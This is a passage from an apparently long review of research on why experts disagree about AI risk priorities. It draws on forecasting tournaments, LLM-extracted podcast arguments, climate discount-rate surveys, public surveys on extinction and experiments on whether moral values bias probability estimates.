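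The two groups also found different questions most informative. For the concerned group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates. If they did, the group's median would fall to 6%, while the typical sceptic's estimate would not change. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that something important must have happened if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds. They doubt that participants simply meant to follow their peers.

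Impressive new AI abilities would hardly narrow the disagreement. The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 makes that outcome look very likely, so both forecasts were probably too low. Yet by the groups' own forecasts, that outcome would leave the median probability of catastrophe at 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics.

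These conditional forecasts may be a poor guide to how people will change their minds. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing people, their median forecast was a 37% chance of catastrophe if that happened. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%. They also expected specific new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several of them later lowered them because policymakers had started to pay attention. Nobody forecast the effect of several cruxes coming true together, which might change people's forecasts much more than any single one.

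### The four hypotheses

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement.

| Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The sides had not engaged with or understood each other | Moderate evidence against |
| They expect different things by 2030 | Explains only a small part |
| They expect different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for |
| They have different worldviews that go beyond AI | Seems true, but the project did not study it in detail |

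The evidence against the first hypothesis is that, by the end, each side could list the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side said for itself. However, a forum reader noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Anyone who starts from one of these arguments will demand that the other side prove its case, so the sceptics may have missed the argument that mattered most.

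Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software and some important tasks to keep needing people. They also gave a 20.4% chance that society would develop such AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The groups also disagreed about whether an advanced AI would be likely to acquire goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

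The fourth hypothesis is that the two groups disagree about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics relied on how quickly the world has usually changed and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while concerned participants thought history was a poor guide to something unprecedented. This may reflect a general difference in outlook, but another forum reader suggested a simpler explanation, that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory because there are no past cases to cite. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to watch the same people argue about subjects other than AI.

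None of the four hypotheses is about moral values, and as in the 2022 tournament, forecasts of a defined event reveal little about the forecasters' values. Some of the sceptics' comments, however, are relevant to how they would rank the risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. If that sceptic adopted the concerned group's probability, the risk might not move up their list, because it is already near the top.

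### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period, the next thousand years. The set included AI causing extinction, reducing the population to less than half its 2023 level, or pushing average life satisfaction in the median country below 4 out of 10, from about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022. The median estimate of the chance of at least one of these outcomes was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

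This looks like near agreement compared with 20% and 0.12%, partly because the set of outcomes is wider. For the wider set, the medians before 2100 were 35% and 7.6%, which reduced the ratio between the groups from about 170 to less than five. But the groups had different outcomes in mind. The sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction by 2100 add up to 0.06%, so nearly all of their 7.6% was for a smaller population or miserable lives. The concerned group considered AI killing everyone intentionally the most likely single outcome, at 12%. Ben, the invented expert who counts all the people who might never live, would not regard these as the same risk.

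The rest of the change comes from timing.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

How much this difference matters for priority depends on how much a person cares about later centuries. Suppose Lena counts only harm before 2100. She would give AI 4.6 times as much priority if she used the concerned group's forecasts as she would if she used the sceptics'. Marco counts harm in every century equally. His choice of forecasts makes almost no difference, because the medians add up to about 39% for the concerned group and 40% for the sceptics. Nadia gives harm in the 22nd century half weight and later harm a quarter. Her totals are about 37% and 19%, so she would give AI about twice as much priority using the concerned group's forecasts. These sums are rough, because medians for separate periods need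 not add up to the median for the whole. For example, the sceptics' forecast for the full thousand years is 30%, not 40%.

The belief share therefore has no fixed value here, even on a single scale. The same difference in forecasts produces a large gap in priority between two people who think like Lena and almost none between two who think like Marco. To work out how much of the gap is due to beliefs about timing, one must first decide how much later harms count, which is a value judgement. Differences in values can also hide a disagreement about forecasts. A concerned participant who cared only about this century and a sceptic who cared equally about all centuries would arrive at similar priorities, 35% and about 40%.

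Timing can also matter for a factual reason. Marco might still put the nearer danger first because future generations will have time to deal with later dangers and will know more about them. This reason depends on what people can fix and when, not on whose suffering counts.

### Arguments on a podcast

The adversarial collaboration took months of work by 22 people. Koçak and colleagues wanted to map disagreements without the disputants' help. They used nearly 500 long interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's effects on people and the premises behind them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared both versions with the source and determined the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each.

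In the September 2026 version of their study, Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types. An earlier version had four, with no separate type for forecasts.

| Type | Example from a guest's argument |
|---|---|
| Factual | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves |
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail |
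| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine |
| Evaluative | Real human interaction is better than interaction with AI |

The first example is a premise that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy never stated. The models added it because his argument depends on it, and they found at least one missing premise like this in the arguments for 76% of conclusions.

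The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest. They first checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for premises that contradicted each other and labelled each contradiction by type. A root disagreement is one that would remain if the two guests settled their other disagreements.

For example, Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that gradual development and countermeasures will keep the dangers manageable. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements are about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could contain the failures of other AIs, and whether countermeasures can be developed in the usual way when there may be no second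 chance.

The table breaks down the root disagreements in two debates by type. The expected share is the share each type would have if guests disagreed equally often about every kind of premise. Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type | Existential risk | Expected | Jobs | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
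| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

So on both topics, guests disagreed about values less often than their use of evaluative premises would predict, and the differences are statistically significant. On AI companionship, evaluative premises made up 33.4% of all disagreements, compared with an expected 25.6%. But with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points below the expected share to 21 points above it. Also, only about a quarter of the pairs of opposing conclusions on companionship actually contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk.

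The 11.1% is a share of the number of disagreements, and one disagreement can matter more than ten others, so the figure does not measure how much of the dispute over existential risk is due to values. For example, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about two causal questions, such as whether the gains will be widely shared, and two evaluative ones, such as whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent help for those it harms. By count, half of their dispute is about values. But if evidence showed that the gains would reach everyone, the evaluative disagreements might not matter in practice.

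Some of the forecast disagreements may also come from comparing interviews from different years. Dalio, for example, spoke in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367. A guest from 2018 and one from 2026 might appear to disagree only because the second had seen eight more years of progress.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments, but the percentages in the table also depend on later steps, when the models decide which premises conflict, what type each conflict is and which ones are roots. Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed at every stage, but models that agree can still share a mistake. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, Yampolskiy's claim that existential risks allow no second chance is labelled factual,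 though it could equally be part of the definition of an existential risk.

### Whether values go unspoken

People often leave their values out of an argument because they think those values are obvious. Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method would wrongly count this silence as agreement, and they give two replies.

They point out that the models fill in missing premises. In the whole collection, the models inferred 42.5% of the evaluative premises from the rest of the argument. The companionship debate also shows that the method can find disagreements about values when they bear directly on the conclusion. These points answer part of the objection, but the models add only what an argument needs to make sense. An argument that AI might kill everyone needs the premise that extinction is bad, which nearly everybody accepts, but not a premise about how many unjust job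 rejections are as bad as one death, or whether future people count as much as present ones. Two guests could disagree completely about those questions without the models adding a premise about either.

The second reply is that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion, although its participants had months to bring up their values. Koçak and colleagues describe that project as showing that causal models and forecasts, rather than moral conflict, drive the disagreement. This goes further than *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which Rosenberg and colleagues did not test a moral explanation and left open how far social incentives, personality and other influences besides evidence shaped people's beliefs. Participants spent their time looking for events that would change a probability, so they had little reason to discuss whether preventing an AI catastrophe matters more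 than preventing discrimination.

Both studies support the narrower claim that people who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe mostly give different accounts of how AI will develop and whether humans can control it. This is to be expected, because whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a factual question.

AI safety and AI ethics disagree about which risk should come first, and neither study compared people who differ on that question. Chloe and Dev, the invented experts who agree on every forecast but rank the risks in opposite orders, would show no disagreement in the collaboration. On the podcast they might both count as pessimists about existential risk, in which case the models would never pair them. Koçak and colleagues included jobs and relationships because critics of the focus on extinction say those risks deserve more attention, but they still compared optimists with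 pessimists within each topic.

To apply their method to the ranking question, researchers could collect conclusions such as "extinction should be the first priority" and "present harms should be the first priority", pair those instead, and see which premises conflict. The podcast's guests lean towards scientific and technical arguments, so the researchers would probably need other material, such as the 2023 pause letter and the reply from Bender, Gebru and their co-authors. They would also need to ask the writers about values missing from the texts, since any values a model filled in would be guesses.

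## Studies that measure values across disciplines

Climate researchers have asked members of different professions for forecasts and ethical judgements in the same survey. A comparison of AI safety and AI ethics researchers could take a similar form. The studies of values that bear on AI priorities instead cover people who build AI systems, people devoted to preventing extinction, and the general public.

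### Climate damage in 1994

For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about how much global warming would cost the world economy. He asked them for a low, a middle and a high estimate of the loss in world output in each of three scenarios. *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) reproduces the answers of the 18 experts who completed this part. The table gives the averages of their middle estimates.

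| Group | Loss if the world warms 3°C by 2090 | Loss if it warms 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The natural scientists expected about nine times as much damage as the mainstream group from 3°C of warming, and about ten times as much from 6°C. But the natural scientists' averages match the answers of two people, who expected losses of 21% and 5% from 3°C. The environmental economists' averages match the answers of three people, one of whom said 16.3% and the others less than 2%. With so few people in each group, one unusual respondent could account for most of a gap between disciplines.

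The survey's estimates of damage as a percentage of world output had to include harms without a market price, such as lost lives and species. Roughgarden and Schneider point out that experts who expected more damage also tended to place more of it outside the national accounts. Someone who puts a high dollar value on a species will report more damage than someone who expects the same extinctions but values them less. The survey therefore mixed severity with moral weight, much as the Delphi study of AI risks did when it put deaths and dollars on one scale.

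The differences matter for policy. Roughgarden and Schneider put the experts' answers into DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. With Nordhaus's estimate of the damage, the best carbon tax for 1995 was about $5 a ton. With damages drawn at random from the experts' answers, the median tax was about $23, and 5% of the results were above $193.

A panel's average also depends on whom the researcher invites. The 18 experts' average estimate of the loss from 3°C of warming was 3.6%, but it would have been 2.4% without the two natural scientists. Keen (2020), in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change*, complains that such surveys diluted scientists' extreme warnings with economists' optimism. The same objection applies to any panel on AI that combines professions into one median.

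Economists' answers from 1994 are also a poor guide to their current views. In a survey of 738 economists by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), respondents widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs.

### The parts of the discount rate

People who agree about climate damage can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, because most of the damage will come later. Economists compare benefits at different dates with a social discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, used a rate of 1.4%, and Nordhaus used 4.5%. A benefit of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $249 today at Stern's rate and about $12 at Nordhaus's.

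Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, wanted to know what such disagreements consist of. They identified 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 197 took part in 2014, of whom 185 gave numbers. Instead of asking only for a discount rate, the researchers also asked for the parts of a standard formula, the simple Ramsey rule:

discount rate = δ + η × g.

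Here g is a forecast of yearly growth in consumption per person over more than a century. The other two parts are mainly ethical. Pure time preference, δ, is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, just because it is later. The number η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

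The economists' median answers were 1.6% for g, 0.5% for δ and 1 for η, which gives a discount rate of 0.5% + 1 × 1.6% = 2.1%. In the earlier example, a benefit of $1,000 arrives in 100 years. With growth of 1.6% a year, people will by then be about 4.9 times as rich, so the money will do only as much good as $204 would today. Time preference of 0.5% a year reduces its present value to about $124.

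The spread of the answers gives a rough estimate of how much of the economists' disagreement was factual. Suppose their answers about the three parts were unrelated. If everyone then accepted the average growth forecast of 1.7%, the variance in the formula's rates would fall by about a third, and the rest would come almost equally from δ and η. But if they all accepted a forecast of 3%, the variance would rise, because the formula multiplies their differences over η by growth. The belief share therefore depends on which forecast they all adopt, as in the earlier example of two experts with different probabilities and weights.

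The formula also predicted the economists' recommendations poorly. Their preferred discount rates, which they gave separately, matched the formula's result for only 36 of them. The median recommendation was 2%, compared with 3% from the formula. Their comments explain some of the difference. Those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than others did, and those who mentioned the growing scarcity of environmental goods recommended rates about one point lower. A researcher who asked only for the formula's components would have missed these considerations.

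The economists also answered a question about the purpose of a discount rate, dividing 100% between justice towards future generations and the returns that investors can expect. Their median weight on justice was 70%. Someone who relied only on investment returns would typically recommend a rate two percentage points higher than someone who relied only on justice. These two people would disagree about whether the rate should express an ethical judgement at all, rather than about forecasts or moral weight.

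The economists recommended rates from 0% to 10% and also gave the lowest and highest rates they could accept. For 77% of them, the acceptable range included 2%. These ranges showed more room for agreement than the recommended rates alone.

### Why philosophers and economists agreed

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. They found only 46 such philosophers, and 29 of them took part in 2016 and 2017. The table compares the two professions' median answers.

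| | Philosophers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.075% | 0.5% |
| Loss of value as people get richer (η) | 1.25 | 1 |
| Weight on justice towards future generations | 80% | 70% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The average recommended rate was 2.27% in both professions, and their growth forecasts did not differ significantly. With growth of 1.6%, the philosophers' medians give a rate of 0.075% + 1.25 × 1.6% = 2.075%, close to the economists' 2.1%. The philosophers' higher η reduces the $1,000 benefit to $137, compared with $204 for the economists, but their lower δ then reduces it only a little further, to $128. The philosophers care more about people who live later, but they also care more about inequality, and they expect later people to be richer. When Nesje and colleagues put each profession's medians for δ and η into an updated version of DICE,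 the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists.

This resembles what Mongin calls spurious unanimity, and it depends on the growth forecast. If both professions came to expect no growth, the philosophers' rate would be 0.075% and the economists' 0.5%. The $1,000 benefit would be worth $928 to the philosophers and $607 to the economists. One philosopher in the survey thought growth could be anywhere from +2% to −2% as climate change gets worse. New evidence about growth could therefore create a dispute between the professions even if nobody's values changed.

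Only 10 to 14 philosophers answered each numerical question, so these comparisons are fragile. The difference in δ was statistically significant, but the difference in η was not. No philosopher gave both median values. Three chose a δ of zero and an η of 2, which would give a discount rate of 3.2% at the same growth rate.

Fourteen of the 29 philosophers gave no numbers, compared with 6% of the economists. Several philosophers thought that the formula leaves out things that matter morally, such as the rights of future people. One wanted η to be zero for wrongful harm to future generations, including climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. The philosophers who did give numbers may be the ones who think most like economists, in which case the two professions agree less than the averages suggest.

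Some answers about δ also included a forecast. One economist proposed a time preference of about 0.2% to allow for the risk of catastrophe. A yearly risk of 0.2% implies about an 18% chance of catastrophe within a century. In a survey about AI, an answer like this would count as a low moral weight on the future, even though it reflects a belief about the probability of catastrophe.

### From climate to AI

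The climate surveys show that experts can give their forecasts and values separately by answering a few short questions. Researchers could ask AI safety and AI ethics researchers for δ in the same way, but δ would not be enough. A discount rate is used to compare similar benefits at different dates, while ranking AI risks means comparing different kinds of harm, such as deaths and unjust job rejections, which requires something like a person trade-off. Economists can also base their forecasts on long records of growth, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so factual disagreement could easily be a larger part of the dispute about AI.

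Time preference matters very little for harms that would happen soon. Even with a δ of 0.5%, a loss of welfare 25 years from now counts only 12% less than the same loss today. If two people agree that an AI attack would kill five million people in 2050 but disagree about whether preventing it should take priority over preventing biased hiring, ordinary time preference can't explain much of their disagreement.

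The difference in δ matters a great deal for extinction. Suppose that every future year would be as good as this one if humanity survived. With the economists' median δ of 0.5%, those years together count as much as 200 years at full weight. With the philosophers' 0.075%, they count as much as 1,333 years, so losing them would be almost seven times as bad. A higher η wouldn't cancel this difference, because extinction takes away whole lives and not just extra income. The most common δ in both professions was zero, which puts no limit on the weight of the future. Two groups that favour the same carbon price could therefore disagree widely about how important it is to prevent extinction.

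### AI practitioners and the public

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared the values of people who work on AI with those of the US public. They surveyed a sample of 743 people that matched the US population on characteristics such as age, race and income, along with 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject. The researchers removed inattentive respondents, leaving 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners.

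Respondents first chose the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. Safety was among the top five for 76% of the public, and more than 60% also chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

Respondents then rated the importance of individual values in four situations: diagnosing patients, judging loan applications, matching advertisements to viewers and recommending films. Practitioners rated most values as less important than the public did. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that about 15% of this difference arose because women and Black people, who gave higher ratings on average, made up a smaller share of the practitioners.

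Finally, respondents decided what developers should do when two values conflict. In every group, most people put safety before autonomy and privacy before performance. The public was almost evenly split between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. About 52% of practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this political difference accounts for roughly 27% of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness.

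People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness over performance, although they were more likely to choose it over privacy. This is some evidence against a simple link between experiencing a harm and giving priority to preventing it. But the question was about designing a single system, and the answers might differ if people had to choose between preventing discrimination and preventing a catastrophe.

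The importance ratings also reflect beliefs. Respondents rated values as most important for the medical system and least important for the film recommendations. Their values presumably stayed the same between screens, while the harm a bad system could do changed. Practitioners may likewise have rated safety lower because they think AI systems are already fairly safe. The conflict questions avoid part of this problem, but unlike swing weighting, they don't specify how much of each value is at stake.

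The survey is only indirectly relevant to the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Its definition of safety covered reliable performance and avoiding physical, emotional and psychological harm, and none of the four situations could lead to mass death. The practitioners came from across the field, and the researchers did not separate those who work on catastrophic risks from those who work on bias. The survey does show that AI practitioners' values can differ from the public's, so researchers can't safely substitute public opinion for experts' values.

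### How bad people think extinction would be

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills almost everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between the first two, because that step accounts for most of the deaths. Parfit thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was worse, because it would also destroy humanity's future.

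In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. They classed participants who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

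Some participants also read a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. Others read that survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers gave two of these versions to people committed to reducing existential risk. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | People committed to reducing existential risk |
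|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% | 86% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 95% |

Without extra information, the British public and the committed group differed by 62 percentage points. When both groups read about a very good future, the difference fell by about 70%, to 18 points. The committed group started close to 100% and had little room to rise, so comparing the logarithms of the odds is fairer. On that scale, the difference fell by about 44%. Much of the apparent disagreement about the value of humanity's future therefore depends on what people imagine that future to be.

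The reminder alone produced about half of the British public's change. Some participants may not have been thinking about later generations, which differs from doubting that the future will be good or caring little about it. In another experiment by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans on average expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse.

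Concern for the immediate victims also affected the answers. Among the British participants, 44% found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and 47% did when it made people sterile instead of killing them. In the US sample, the change for zebras was smaller, and the change for sterility was not statistically significant.

The committed group consisted of 71 people whom the researchers found through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, so it differs from a sample of AI safety researchers. Everyone in it had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. As with the effective altruists in the 2022 tournament, it is unclear whether they held their views before they joined. The researchers did not recruit AI ethics researchers as a group, so we can't assume that AI ethics researchers would answer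 like the public.

### When probabilities and priorities come apart

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people separately how likely extinction is and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. They surveyed 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 people in China in 2023. Among the Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%, and the median threshold for making prevention the highest priority was 30%. In China the medians were 15% and 40%.

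The Americans' 5% is close to the 6% median that Coleman and colleagues cite from the 80 experts in the 2022 tournament. Coleman and colleagues add that many experts would prioritize extinction at much lower probabilities than the public would. If so, the public and these experts disagree about priorities despite giving similar probabilities, and the belief share would be close to zero. The public's figure is shaky, though, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that people give vastly lower estimates when they answer in odds.

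When the researchers asked about extinction alone, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and had the widest spread of rankings. Agreement that a risk should be "the highest priority" may therefore be a poor guide to how people would rank it against other issues.

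Two experiments tested whether these judgements depend on one another. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants were initially asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This question made the greater scale of extinction easier to notice. The median probability of extinction they then required to make preventing it the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than the other participants did.

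In the other experiment, some of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the group without the lesson, but the two groups' priorities were almost identical. The lesson may have lowered participants' probability estimates while making them pay more attention to the size of the harm, so that the two effects cancelled out. But the results also fit the researchers' suggestion that people's priorities are fairly fixed and do not follow from the probabilities and values they state.

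If that is true of AI experts as well, their rankings might not change even if both sides accepted the same probability, including where the formula predicts agreement. But experts who have spent years thinking about a risk may connect their forecasts and priorities more closely than the public does. Coleman and colleagues also asked about extinction from any cause, and did not closely examine whether people give more weight to those already alive, which a survey of AI researchers would need to ask.

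## Experiments on whether values change stated probabilities

Asking an expert for her probability and her moral weights in separate questions helps only if one answer doesn't influence the other. Suppose Erin, the invented expert who gives a pathogen attack a 2% chance, would have said 1% if she cared less about mass death. Part of the gap between her forecast and Farid's would then come from a difference in values. Psychologists have tested for this influence by keeping the risk the same and changing only what is at stake or who is to blame. Most of their participants were members of the public answering online, so applying the results to AI experts takes some guesswork.

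### Poisoned apples and falling bombs

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether people think an outcome is more likely because it is worse. All participants saw the same three pictures of an orchard, each made of 2,236 coloured cells, in which yellow cells stood for trees with bad apples. Yellow cells made up less than 5%, half or more than 90% of the orchard. Some participants read that the bad apples were sour, and others read that they were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. Both groups estimated the chance that a randomly picked apple would be bad.

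In the experiments in Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), people gave higher probability estimates when the apples were poisonous. The thesis's statistics imply an average difference of about five percentage points among the 73 people in the first experiment. In two repeats, with 100 and 227 people, the difference was about three points. Severity explained 9%, 4% and 2% of the variation between participants in the three experiments.

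The thesis also contains two experiments that the article left out, and neither found an effect. In the scenario, a bomber was running out of fuel, and its bomb would fall either in a river or on land. Participants gave much the same probability that the bomb would hit land whether the land was a crowded city or empty fields.

Harris thought the difference was that the farmer could still do something. If he underestimates the danger, his daughter may die, but if he overestimates it, he only takes some unnecessary precautions. In the bomber story, nothing depends on the estimate. To test this explanation, Harris gave 192 people the poisoned-apple story with different endings. Some read that the farmer wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt the girl, while others read that he had run out of options. The estimates were about three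 points higher when the farmer was still deciding.

A final experiment, about debris falling from training flights, gave a less clear result. Severity raised the estimates when the air force wanted them to choose a training site, but not when it had no other site. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant.

These results suggest that people guard against the more harmful error, much as Rudner thought scientists must when they accept a hypothesis. Fear explains the results less well, because the girl's death is just as frightening when nobody can prevent it. Harris also suspects that people don't notice they are doing this. He cites a bargaining experiment in which buyers and sellers of a used truck made overoptimistic guesses about each other's price limits. When they learned the real limits, some still believed their own guesses and decided that the other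 person was lying. If experts are equally unaware of the bias, asking them to be honest won't remove it.

Another proposed explanation for such effects is that high stakes excite people, who mistake their excitement for a sign that the event is likely. Vosgerau (2010) argued for this in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, but De Molière and Harris (2016) could not replicate the results, and their analysis of the combined data favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

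A bias of three percentage points could have a large or small effect on forecasts of AI catastrophe, depending on whether it adds to an estimate or multiplies its odds. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If caution adds three points to any estimate, it could raise the superforecasters' figure to 3.38%, more than enough to close the gap. But a rise from 50% to 53% also multiplies the odds by about 1.13, and if caution has that effect on any estimate, it would raise 0.38% to only 0.43%.

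We can't tell from the orchard experiments which possibility is right. The effect was about as large in percentage points for rare bad apples as for common ones, which fits the first possibility. But participants answered on a scale with steps of five points, so nobody could answer 1%. Even with sour apples, their average estimate for the rarest case was 13%, when the true figure was below 5%.

### Moral disapproval

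AI experts also disapprove of things, such as companies racing each other or selling biased software. *No Child Left Alone* (Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka, 2016) tested whether disapproval makes a situation seem more dangerous. The research comprised six studies with more than 1,300 people, according to WGBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk* (2016). The studies described children whose parents had left them alone, and varied only the reason for the parent's absence. An accident had kept the parent away, or the parent had gone to work, volunteer for a charity, relax or meet a lover.

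People rated the danger 6.99 out of 10 on average, and the most common rating was 10. The less acceptable they found the parent's reason for being away, the more danger they thought the child was in. They thought children were safer when an accident had separated them from their parents than when the parents had left on purpose. Thomas and colleagues argue that the opposite is more likely, since a parent who plans to leave can buckle the child in and park in the shade.

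In a discussion of the study by Econlib (2016), some readers replied that a parent who leaves a child to meet a lover may be careless in other ways too. Another reader answered that this doesn't explain the results for volunteering. The first objection is stronger for AI, because an expert who thinks an AI company puts profit before safety has both a moral complaint against it and a good reason to expect accidents. If she strongly disapproves of the company and also forecasts a high risk, that isn't evidence of bias.

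O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, avoided much of this problem by describing the exposure in detail. In one of their stories, Joe gets stuck in a lift with five strangers for 25 minutes. He is on his way either to restore power to an elderly neighbour's air conditioner or to buy cocaine. His motive doesn't affect how the virus spreads, yet the 841 participants gave slightly higher risk estimates for people with bad motives.

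Answers about morally bad motives were on average 0.11 standard deviations higher than answers about good ones. If answers followed a bell curve, a random answer about a bad motive would be higher than a random answer about a good one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if motives made no difference. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes the result more credible, but Thomas and Stanford were on the team, so it isn't an independent replication.

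O'Connor and colleagues began with an example from July 2020, when the Texas Medical Association rated going to the beach as riskier than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although researchers had widely found outdoor spaces to be safer. Its experts may have been partly rating whether people ought to go to the beach. This is only one case, but it suggests that experts' values may also affect their risk estimates.

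In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) changed people's moral views directly. Participants who read an argument that the death penalty is wrong whatever its consequences became less likely to believe that it deters crime. Their beliefs about how often the state executes innocent people also changed. An argument from principle contains no information about crime rates, so the change in beliefs about deterrence is hard to explain as a reasonable inference. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto think this is how groups with different values come to hold different factual beliefs.

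According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, Liu and Ditto found that people with strong moral convictions and a high opinion of their own knowledge were more likely to hold factual beliefs that matched their moral views. Many participants in debates about AI fit this description. Researchers could run a similar experiment with AI experts by giving half of them an essay about what we owe future generations that contains no information about AI, then asking all of them to estimate the probability of extinction.

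*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations, such as loyalty to a friend accused of a crime, as legitimate grounds for believing something the evidence did not support. An AI researcher might similarly feel that it is irresponsible to call extinction unlikely, or that giving any probability for it helps AI companies advertise how powerful their products are.

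### Feelings and group loyalty

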